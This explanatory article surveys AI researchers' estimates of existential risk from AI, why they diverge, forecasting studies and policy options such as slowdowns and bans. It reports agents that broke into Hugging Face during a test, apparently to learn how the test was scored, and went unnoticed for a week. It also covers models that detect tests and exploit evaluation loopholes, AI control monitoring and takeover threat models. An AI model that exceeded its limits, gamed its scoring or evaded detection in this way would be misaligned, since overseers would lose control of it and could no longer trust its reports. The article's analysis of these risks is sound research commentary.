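| Nora Belrose, 2023–24 | AI takeover | none reported | about 1% |

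Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure in a September post on X supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that current chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

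Hinton, who is not primarily a safety researcher, agreed on the BBC's *Newsnight* in the same week that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not "an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, and International Business Times Australia quotes him as having told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". His 10% is better read as a claim that the risk is too large to ignore than as a calculation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

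The chance of an AI takeover is different from the chance of extinction, because humanity could survive a takeover. Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that humanity would then have about a 25% chance of dying out over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction. Shlegeris and Hubinger may therefore hardly differ on extinction, although Shlegeris's "35%" looks far more pessimistic than Hubinger's "over 10%".

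Christiano has given several risk estimates, for different outcomes and under different assumptions. He founded the Alignment Research Center and helped create the method of training AI systems on human feedback (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He described these numbers as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones. A constant 4% annual risk would reach only about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the risk to rise.

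In a lecture in Toronto in November, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes him as putting "maybe 20 percent" on misaligned AI disrupting his listeners' normal lives within a year, a broader outcome than a takeover because it includes collateral damage. A week later, he said in a podcast interview that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

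These statements are consistent because the coin flip assumes that developers take the fastest path, while the others allow for some caution. It is less clear whether his own one-year estimate rose from 4% to 10% in two months, since 4% is already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. The estimate probably rose somewhat, because Constantin reports that recent evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, had changed his view.

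The highest figures come from MIRI. According to *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's case, its research leaders would put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Because this figure applies only if governments don't act, it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's. A MIRI researcher who gave governments a 50% chance of acting in time could have an overall estimate not much above 45%.

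### Researchers with low estimates

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR AI, a research non-profit. Belrose, one of the interviewees, gave an AI takeover a probability of about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, an outcome she put at about 5% and thought could be a "fate worse than death". Alex Turner, another interviewee, gave no number in the published account, but he thought many assumptions behind the usual story of misaligned takeover no longer held. He argued that language models generally understand what people mean by a request, and he expected that if AI ever did take over, a person would have told it to.

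Belrose and Turner were in a minority, and seven of the 17 accepted the misaligned takeover story to some degree. But low estimates were common in the larger of the two 2021 surveys, in which safety and governance researchers gave a median probability of 5% for an existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years. These figures predate ChatGPT, and some respondents may have revised their estimates since.

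Researchers with low estimates are easy to overlook because their views are less newsworthy. But researchers may also feel pressure to give low estimates in public. In the discussion of his survey, Bensinger suggested that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. Another participant in the discussion admitted to having given unusually low numbers when talking to people whom high ones might put off. Such pressures could explain why Bensinger's respondents gave higher estimates in his survey than most researchers had given in public. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than his, so reticence in public can't be the full explanation.

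### The "From Inside AI" interviews

Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in *From Inside AI*, a series of video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, released the series after Coxon's resignation. Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

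Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania described the series. It found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. Those who agreed to take part mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon that OpenAI and Anthropic are gambling with people's lives. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

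The interviews are good evidence that some people who know the technology well fear extinction and will say so on camera, but they can't show how common the fear is. If only 1% of the staff at a company of 3,000 thought extinction as likely as not, that would be 30 people, enough for Palisade to fill a 12-person series twice.

Viewers may also wonder whether employees exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells them to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Some people accused Hubinger of this kind of exaggeration, since his post appeared weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation, according to Axios. But Hubinger also wrote that his employer had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, which seems unlikely to promote the company. Employees who own shares also have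 a financial reason to play the danger down. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

### Does worry bring people into the field, or does the field make them worried?

Safety researchers give higher estimates than AI researchers at large, perhaps because worried people are more likely to join the field or because joining it makes people more worried.

The first explanation almost certainly accounts for part of the gap. People who think the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible have little reason to make a career of reducing it. In one earlier set of interviews, AI researchers who expected AGI sooner were more interested in working on alignment. AI ethicists, who tend to doubt that AGI is close, are unlikely to appear in surveys of safety researchers.

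People who join the field are exposed for years to arguments that most AI researchers never examine, and to colleagues who find many of them convincing. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that too many people in the field defer to a few leading figures, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many do so without realising it. Working in the field can also lower a researcher's estimate, for example if they test a feared behaviour and find it rare or easy to correct.

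Most of the available evidence fits both explanations. MIRI's staff may have been gloomier than OpenAI's in 2021 because gloomy people applied to MIRI or because working there made people gloomy. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, has said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may have seen more alarming evidence, but unworried people may also be more likely to leave, or the company may promote people who share its founders' fears.

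To tell whether safety researchers were already worried when they entered the field or became worried while working in it, someone would have to survey people before they choose a career and follow them for several years. If future safety researchers gave a median extinction risk of 25% as students and again five years later, their worry would have preceded the job. If their median started at 10%, like that of their classmates, and rose to 25% while their classmates' median did not change, the field would be the more likely cause.

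A study of this kind would have to track people who leave the field. If five researchers estimate the risk at 5% and five at 35%, their mean estimate is 20%. If three of the least worried then leave, the mean of the remaining seven rises to about 26%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Training programmes could run a cleaner test. Many have more good applicants than places, so they could choose among the borderline candidates by lottery and later survey both the winners and the losers. If the winners' estimates rose much more, taking part would be the cause. This would not show whether good arguments or social pressure had moved them. To investigate that, a programme could give some of the losers the same reading without the company of other researchers, and include the best arguments for low estimates.

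Until someone does this, the 25% figure from the summit is weak evidence about the size of the risk. People who think the risk is high are more likely to become safety researchers, just as people who believe in God are more likely to become priests. But discarding safety researchers' estimates entirely would be as wrong as treating them as unbiased, because some researchers joined the safety field after examining arguments that others had ignored.

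### What safety specialists thought their movement had got wrong

McLean also asked his 17 interviewees about the safety movement's biggest mistakes. He counted only those who raised each subject, so people who did not mention a mistake may still have agreed that it was one. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many of the complaints were about MIRI, but none of the several people he approached there was available.

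The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the movement relied too much on long theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Turner said these arguments depended on loose analogies and that their proponents rarely looked for ways to test them. Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work, saying researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought the best work had since become empirical.

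Eight interviewees found the movement too insular. Some thought it had dismissed AI ethicists too quickly, who often want the same audits and safety tests. Others wanted more contact with universities and the social sciences. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all partly inspired by fear of AI, was probably bad. Daniel Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Adam Gleave went further and said the safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

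The interviewees were divided over public campaigning. Four thought some advocates, including Yudkowsky and the campaign group PauseAI, risked putting people off with extreme or strange messages, while David Krueger thought the movement was too afraid of dramatic language. Three said advocating a pause was a mistake and one supported a pause, but the subject did not come up in every interview. In answer to a different question, three favoured slowing AI development in some way.

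Three interviewees also said that the movement had long underestimated public outreach and government policy. Holly Elmore, who wanted far more public outreach, suspected that technically minded people had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they already enjoyed. Leaders in the field now seem to accept much of this criticism, since the summit's respondents in 2026 ranked advocacy and policy highest for extra investment and technical research near the bottom.

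## Why the estimates differ so widely

Question wording and the selection of respondents explain some of the spread in p(doom), but people who answer the same carefully defined question can still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study in which one group of well-informed people began with a median estimate of 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while another began with 0.1%. Several smaller disagreements about the steps leading to extinction can produce a gap that wide, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together.

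### Four steps to extinction

For a misaligned AI system to kill everyone, somebody must first build superintelligence. It must have aims that conflict with human survival, people must fail to detect or correct those aims in time, and the failure must leave no survivors. The chance of extinction by this route is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The table shows how three invented people might estimate the risk by 2100.

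| Step | Sceptic | Worried | Nearly certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| It has harmful aims | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| People fail to detect or correct them | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| The failure kills everyone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Extinction by this route | 0.1% | 9% | about 87% |

The highest estimate is nearly 900 times the lowest, although these people differ by no more than a factor of ten on any one step. They differ least on whether anyone builds superintelligence. If the sceptic raised her figure for that step alone to 0.95, her estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.19%. If she instead adopted the highest figure for one of the other steps, her estimate would rise to 0.49% for failed correction, 0.95% for harmful aims, or 0.98% for killing everyone. The last two steps matter most because their figures differ by the largest ratios.

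High estimates are also more sensitive than low ones to doubt about a single step. The person whose estimate is 87% would drop to about 9% if he accepted the sceptic's view of harmful aims and changed nothing else. To reach 90% with four equal steps, someone needs more than 97% confidence in each. If p(doom) includes disempowerment, the last step is no longer needed, and the three estimates become 1%, 18% and 88%.

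This kind of calculation is easy to misuse. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and multiplied these to get a 2% chance of winning. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Each stage that Trump survived was a reason to expect him to survive the next, so the later odds should have been much better than even.

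The steps towards extinction may depend on one another in the same way. Suppose superintelligence exists and alignment is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy. Each of the remaining three steps has a 90% probability if alignment is hard and a 10% probability if it is easy. The average probability of each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the bad steps tend to happen together. Dependence can also lower the probability of extinction, since a system with obviously harmful aims would be easier to catch.

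A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Someone could use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system far short of superintelligence could help start a nuclear war. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that people might hand over control voluntarily, because companies that kept slow human decision-makers would lose to companies that didn't. Adding a 1% risk from such routes would hardly change the 87% estimate, but it would multiply the sceptic's total by about eleven.

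Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the best-known case for near certainty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is conditional, so their claim concerns only the last three steps, and it assumes that AI is built with methods at all like today's. They do not claim to know how the disaster would unfold, and compare it to an ice cube in hot water, where nobody can predict each molecule's path but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Soares has also argued that survival requires many things to go right, which would make the table above the wrong way round.

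### Whether anyone will build superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence cite the speed of recent progress and the prospect of AI systems doing the research that improves them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including academics and current and former staff of frontier developers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that carry out whole research projects alone. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

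Many interviewees doubted that progress would become explosive. Limits on computing power came up in eleven interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished running experiments from having good ideas, and often thought the ideas would be harder to automate. Staff at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path ahead, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

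One former employee of a frontier developer said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises. But strong believers also tend to leave universities for these companies, and the companies have investors to impress, so the divide doesn't show who is right. The 25 participants also weren't a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on self-improvement.

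The strongest sceptical arguments are about what the progress is leading to. LeCun has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a sound model of the physical world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that even when a technology improves quickly, organisations take decades to rebuild their work around it, and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think that the concept of "superintelligence" confuses intelligence with power, because a system's power depends on what people let it control, and people with AI tools become more capable too.

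Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. So far, people who expected more progress have been closer to the truth. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict language models' performance on several tests, and the models did significantly better than expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters' predictions were less accurate than the experts'.

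Disagreement about this step explains little of the gap in the institute's 2023 study. The sceptical group gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450.

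### Whether it would have harmful aims

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution. Training rewards useful behaviour without determining the aims behind it. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Someone studying early humans could not easily have predicted this. A system trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something only loosely connected with helping people, and pursue it once it had the means.

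Growiec and Prettner add that people would struggle to specify good aims even for a machine that adopted them perfectly. Governments already use imperfect measures of a flourishing society, such as GDP, and these tend to become less reliable once people optimise for them. The difference between the measure and the real goal matters more as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

LeCun, who puts p(doom) below 1%, replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into machines. His argument works well against the fear of resentful robots found in films, but less well against "instrumental convergence", researchers' name for the idea that control helps with almost any aim.

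William MacAskill, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, criticised the book's comparison of AI training to evolution. He argued that developers can inspect a system's internal workings, test it in thousands of artificial situations and retrain it when it goes wrong, none of which was possible in evolution. He also thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment. For example, a system that flatters its users too much is imperfectly aligned but has no obvious reason to overthrow them.

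*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised a related point with Soares at a public event in March 2026. Kestin's point was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model can understand what people want without wanting it too. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings, so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 for this step both seem hard to defend.

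### Whether people would notice in time

Researchers also disagree about whether developers could correct a system that had harmful aims. Engineers normally make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, and LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, as jet engines did. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once a system is strong enough to take over, because developers can test it only while it is too weak to do so and must then rely on those results. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repair.

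Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Outsiders may see even less if companies keep their best research systems for internal use, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

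In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that people may get only one chance to align a system that could take over, but argues that they can learn beforehand by studying similar failures in weaker systems. He also expects AI systems to help with alignment research before they can take over. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work on a further safeguard, "AI control". Developers using it assume that a capable model may be hostile and take measures, such as having a weaker but more trustworthy model monitor it, to stop it from doing serious damage.

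Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on alignment. They argue that companies could restrict what an AI system can reach, audit its work and keep people responsible for important decisions, just as banks don't rely on every clerk being honest. They also think that a system that took orders absurdly literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. That argument works well against the careless paperclip machine but less well against a system capable of a treacherous turn.

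Christiano's answer is strong if several years separate the first dangerous failures from systems that nobody could stop. But if automated research shortens those years to weeks, people may have little time to learn from the failures.

### Whether everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use the Earth's energy and materials for its own purposes, much as builders destroy an ants' nest without caring about the ants. It might also remove people because they could build a rival. The concerned participants in the 2023 study compared the risk to what happened when humans reached new continents and often drove the large mammals there to extinction.

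The sceptics thought killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI. Some stressed that the AI would need great physical capabilities as well as intellectual ones. People live on remote islands and in polar research stations, and a system that killed the workers who maintain its power supply before robots could replace them would soon shut down. This is a strong objection to predictions of extinction within the next few years, but it weakens if AI systems come to run most factories and power stations.

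Other researchers accept that a takeover is quite likely but doubt that everyone would die. Christiano has argued that keeping humanity alive would take a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, so even very slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them. Greenblatt has similar doubts and guesses that humanity would probably survive a takeover.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 add

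In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

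The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate a long, difficult task that nobody asked them to do. It provides little evidence about whether they can surpass people at almost everything, since human criminals also break into companies' computers. However, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September that the company's newer model, Astra, might mark the beginning of artificial general intelligence.

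The evidence on harmful aims is mixed. The agents ignored the limits that their developers had intended, as one would expect if the argument about training is right. But if METR is right about their purpose, they were seeking a good score by harmful means, as in the milder cases of specification gaming that researchers had seen for years. Nobody has shown that they had a lasting aim of gaining power. Yudkowsky would say that the difference between these two aims may matter little once such agents are capable enough.

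The worst news was how long detection took. According to its own report, OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. However, people did find out, and OpenAI then contained the agents. Someone who expects society to react to warnings can also point to Altman and Amodei, who both spoke of slowing down afterwards. But no one can tell from the known incidents how many others went unnoticed, and a week's delay would be far more serious with a stronger system.

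The incidents provide almost no evidence about the final step. The agents attacked computers, and nobody has yet observed an AI system trying to survive without human workers or to kill people on a large scale.

### Does knowledge make people worried?

Some safety researchers suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. To investigate this for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field had attended.

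Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also tended to want AGI sooner.

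Many respondents fell somewhere between these camps. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics gave an average of 3.1 to the statement that future AIs will be tools without goals, which is almost neutral. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to guard against it.

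Familiarity with safety research was low in Field's survey. 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence at least fairly well (the abstract incorrectly describes this as the share who had heard of it), while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew the field of "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

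Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The ten or so safety researchers, who know these terms from work and worry more than most, could alone produce much of a correlation this small.

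Field also tested whether reading can change respondents' concern by randomly assigning them one of four short passages. Three gave warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years of study.

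The Harvard event gave its audience a longer exposure, with Soares speaking for 13 minutes and then answering questions from Kestin and the audience for about 50 more. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the risk assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points, and most people did not change their answer.

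Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. So hearing the case can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term. But the study had no comparison group, its audience was self-selected, and Soares himself co-wrote it. People who have just heard a persuasive speaker may also feel pressure to agree. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their estimates, which fits poorly with the theory that knowledge produces concern.

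### When sceptics and worried experts argue

Long conversations between informed people should reduce the disagreement if ignorance explains most of it. The Forecasting Research Institute first tested this from June to October 2022, in a tournament that offered experts and superforecasters cash for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds.

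Neither group was ideal for judging extinction risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. People who feared AI more also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear war more, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general. By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the shorter-term forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, which gives no strong reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

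For the 2023 study, the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention AI was getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, not the sceptics' arguments.

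The definition of catastrophe made the gap look especially wide. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Disempowerment without such a collapse did not count. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity or widespread misery, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

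The institute also looked for "cruxes", events that would change people's minds if they happened. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet learning whether this had happened was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a worked example of why even a good crux narrows the gap so little. A sceptic whose estimate starts at 1% might rise to 3.4% if the worrying event occurred and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of a similar kind, but breaking into a company doesn't show that an AI can survive independently of its developers.

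The two sides also started from different assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. Each side can cite historical precedents, but there is no agreed way to decide which apply. Both groups said they would revise their views considerably if their own peers did, perhaps because they would infer that their peers had seen important new evidence.

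The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides more recent forecasts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts also gave estimates assuming slow progress, in which AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and assuming rapid progress, in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. Insider.gr reports the median estimates made without either assumption.

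| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The chance of extinction would be lower than these figures. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at about 2% and experts at 12%. The experts' lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that experts had become less worried, because the institute recruited a different panel. Both groups answered before the July incidents.

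The experts' estimate for 2100 was five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. The first step in the invented chain could not alone produce nearly so large an increase, but the experts thought faster progress would also leave society less time to adapt. Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. So the superforecasters expected serious accidents at least as much as the experts did, but thought it less likely that one would grow into a catastrophe. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to force governments to impose safeguards before a tenth of humanity died.

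## From a risk estimate to a view on halting AI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research at the two companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Hubinger and Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, replied publicly that he was right about the danger. All three thought AI might soon kill everyone, but neither Hubinger nor Marks said he was leaving.

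A researcher's p(doom) isn't enough to determine whether they should support a halt, because it reflects how they expect AI development to go. They also need to estimate the risk if a halt happens and weigh the halt's other drawbacks. A researcher with a p(doom) of 50% who thinks a halt would drive development into secret laboratories and raise the risk to 60% should oppose it. Another with a p(doom) of 5% who thinks governments could easily arrange a halt, and that it would cut the risk to 1%, has a good reason to support it.

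### Six positions, from safety work to a permanent ban

The mildest response is to work on safety inside a frontier developer, as Hubinger does. People who choose this usually reason that somebody will build these systems anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can improve its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards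 are too low to make up for this.

Binding safety rules would also reach companies that don't care about their reputation. Amodei now supports such rules too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that he proposes having government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models for dangers such as loss of control, and letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that fails. Development would continue as long as models passed. President Trump's opposition to binding AI rules is a large political obstacle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin (2026) counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes.

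In a negotiated slowdown, companies or countries agree to advance more slowly without stopping. Leo Gao of OpenAI supports one because no company or country is willing to stop alone, according to statements collected in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes ways a government might impose a slowdown. One is to make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Another is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

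The group gives an example in which AI, developed at full speed, has a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly. Regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three frontier companies shared that 40% risk, each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The forecasters admit that this limit is enormously high, and note that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The numbers are illustrative, but someone who accepted similar ones could think catastrophe probable and still recommend less than a halt, because 40% may be the best the United States can do alone if going lower would let a less careful country take the lead.

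A conditional pause is a developer's promise to stop if its competitors verifiably stop too. It is meant to solve the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Suppose two companies would both rather stop together than race each other. Each still does better by racing, because it wins the market if the other stops and avoids being left behind if the other races, so both race. If both make conditional promises and each can check on the other, neither has to fear stopping alone. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought so, which is close to a conditional promise but much weaker than a commitment with a named trigger.

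Yudkowsky wants governments to impose an international halt without waiting for companies to volunteer. He believes that almost any attempt to build superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone, so the builder's caution would make little difference and a slowdown would mostly postpone the disaster. His colleague Soares agrees, and both would allow development to resume if people understood how to do it safely.

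Supporters of a permanent ban do not expect superintelligence ever to become safe to build. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people cannot control a system much more intelligent than themselves, however long they study the problem. If he is right, a condition such as "until it is safe" would never be met. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). As a national law, it would not by itself stop anyone abroad.

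### What researchers have publicly supported

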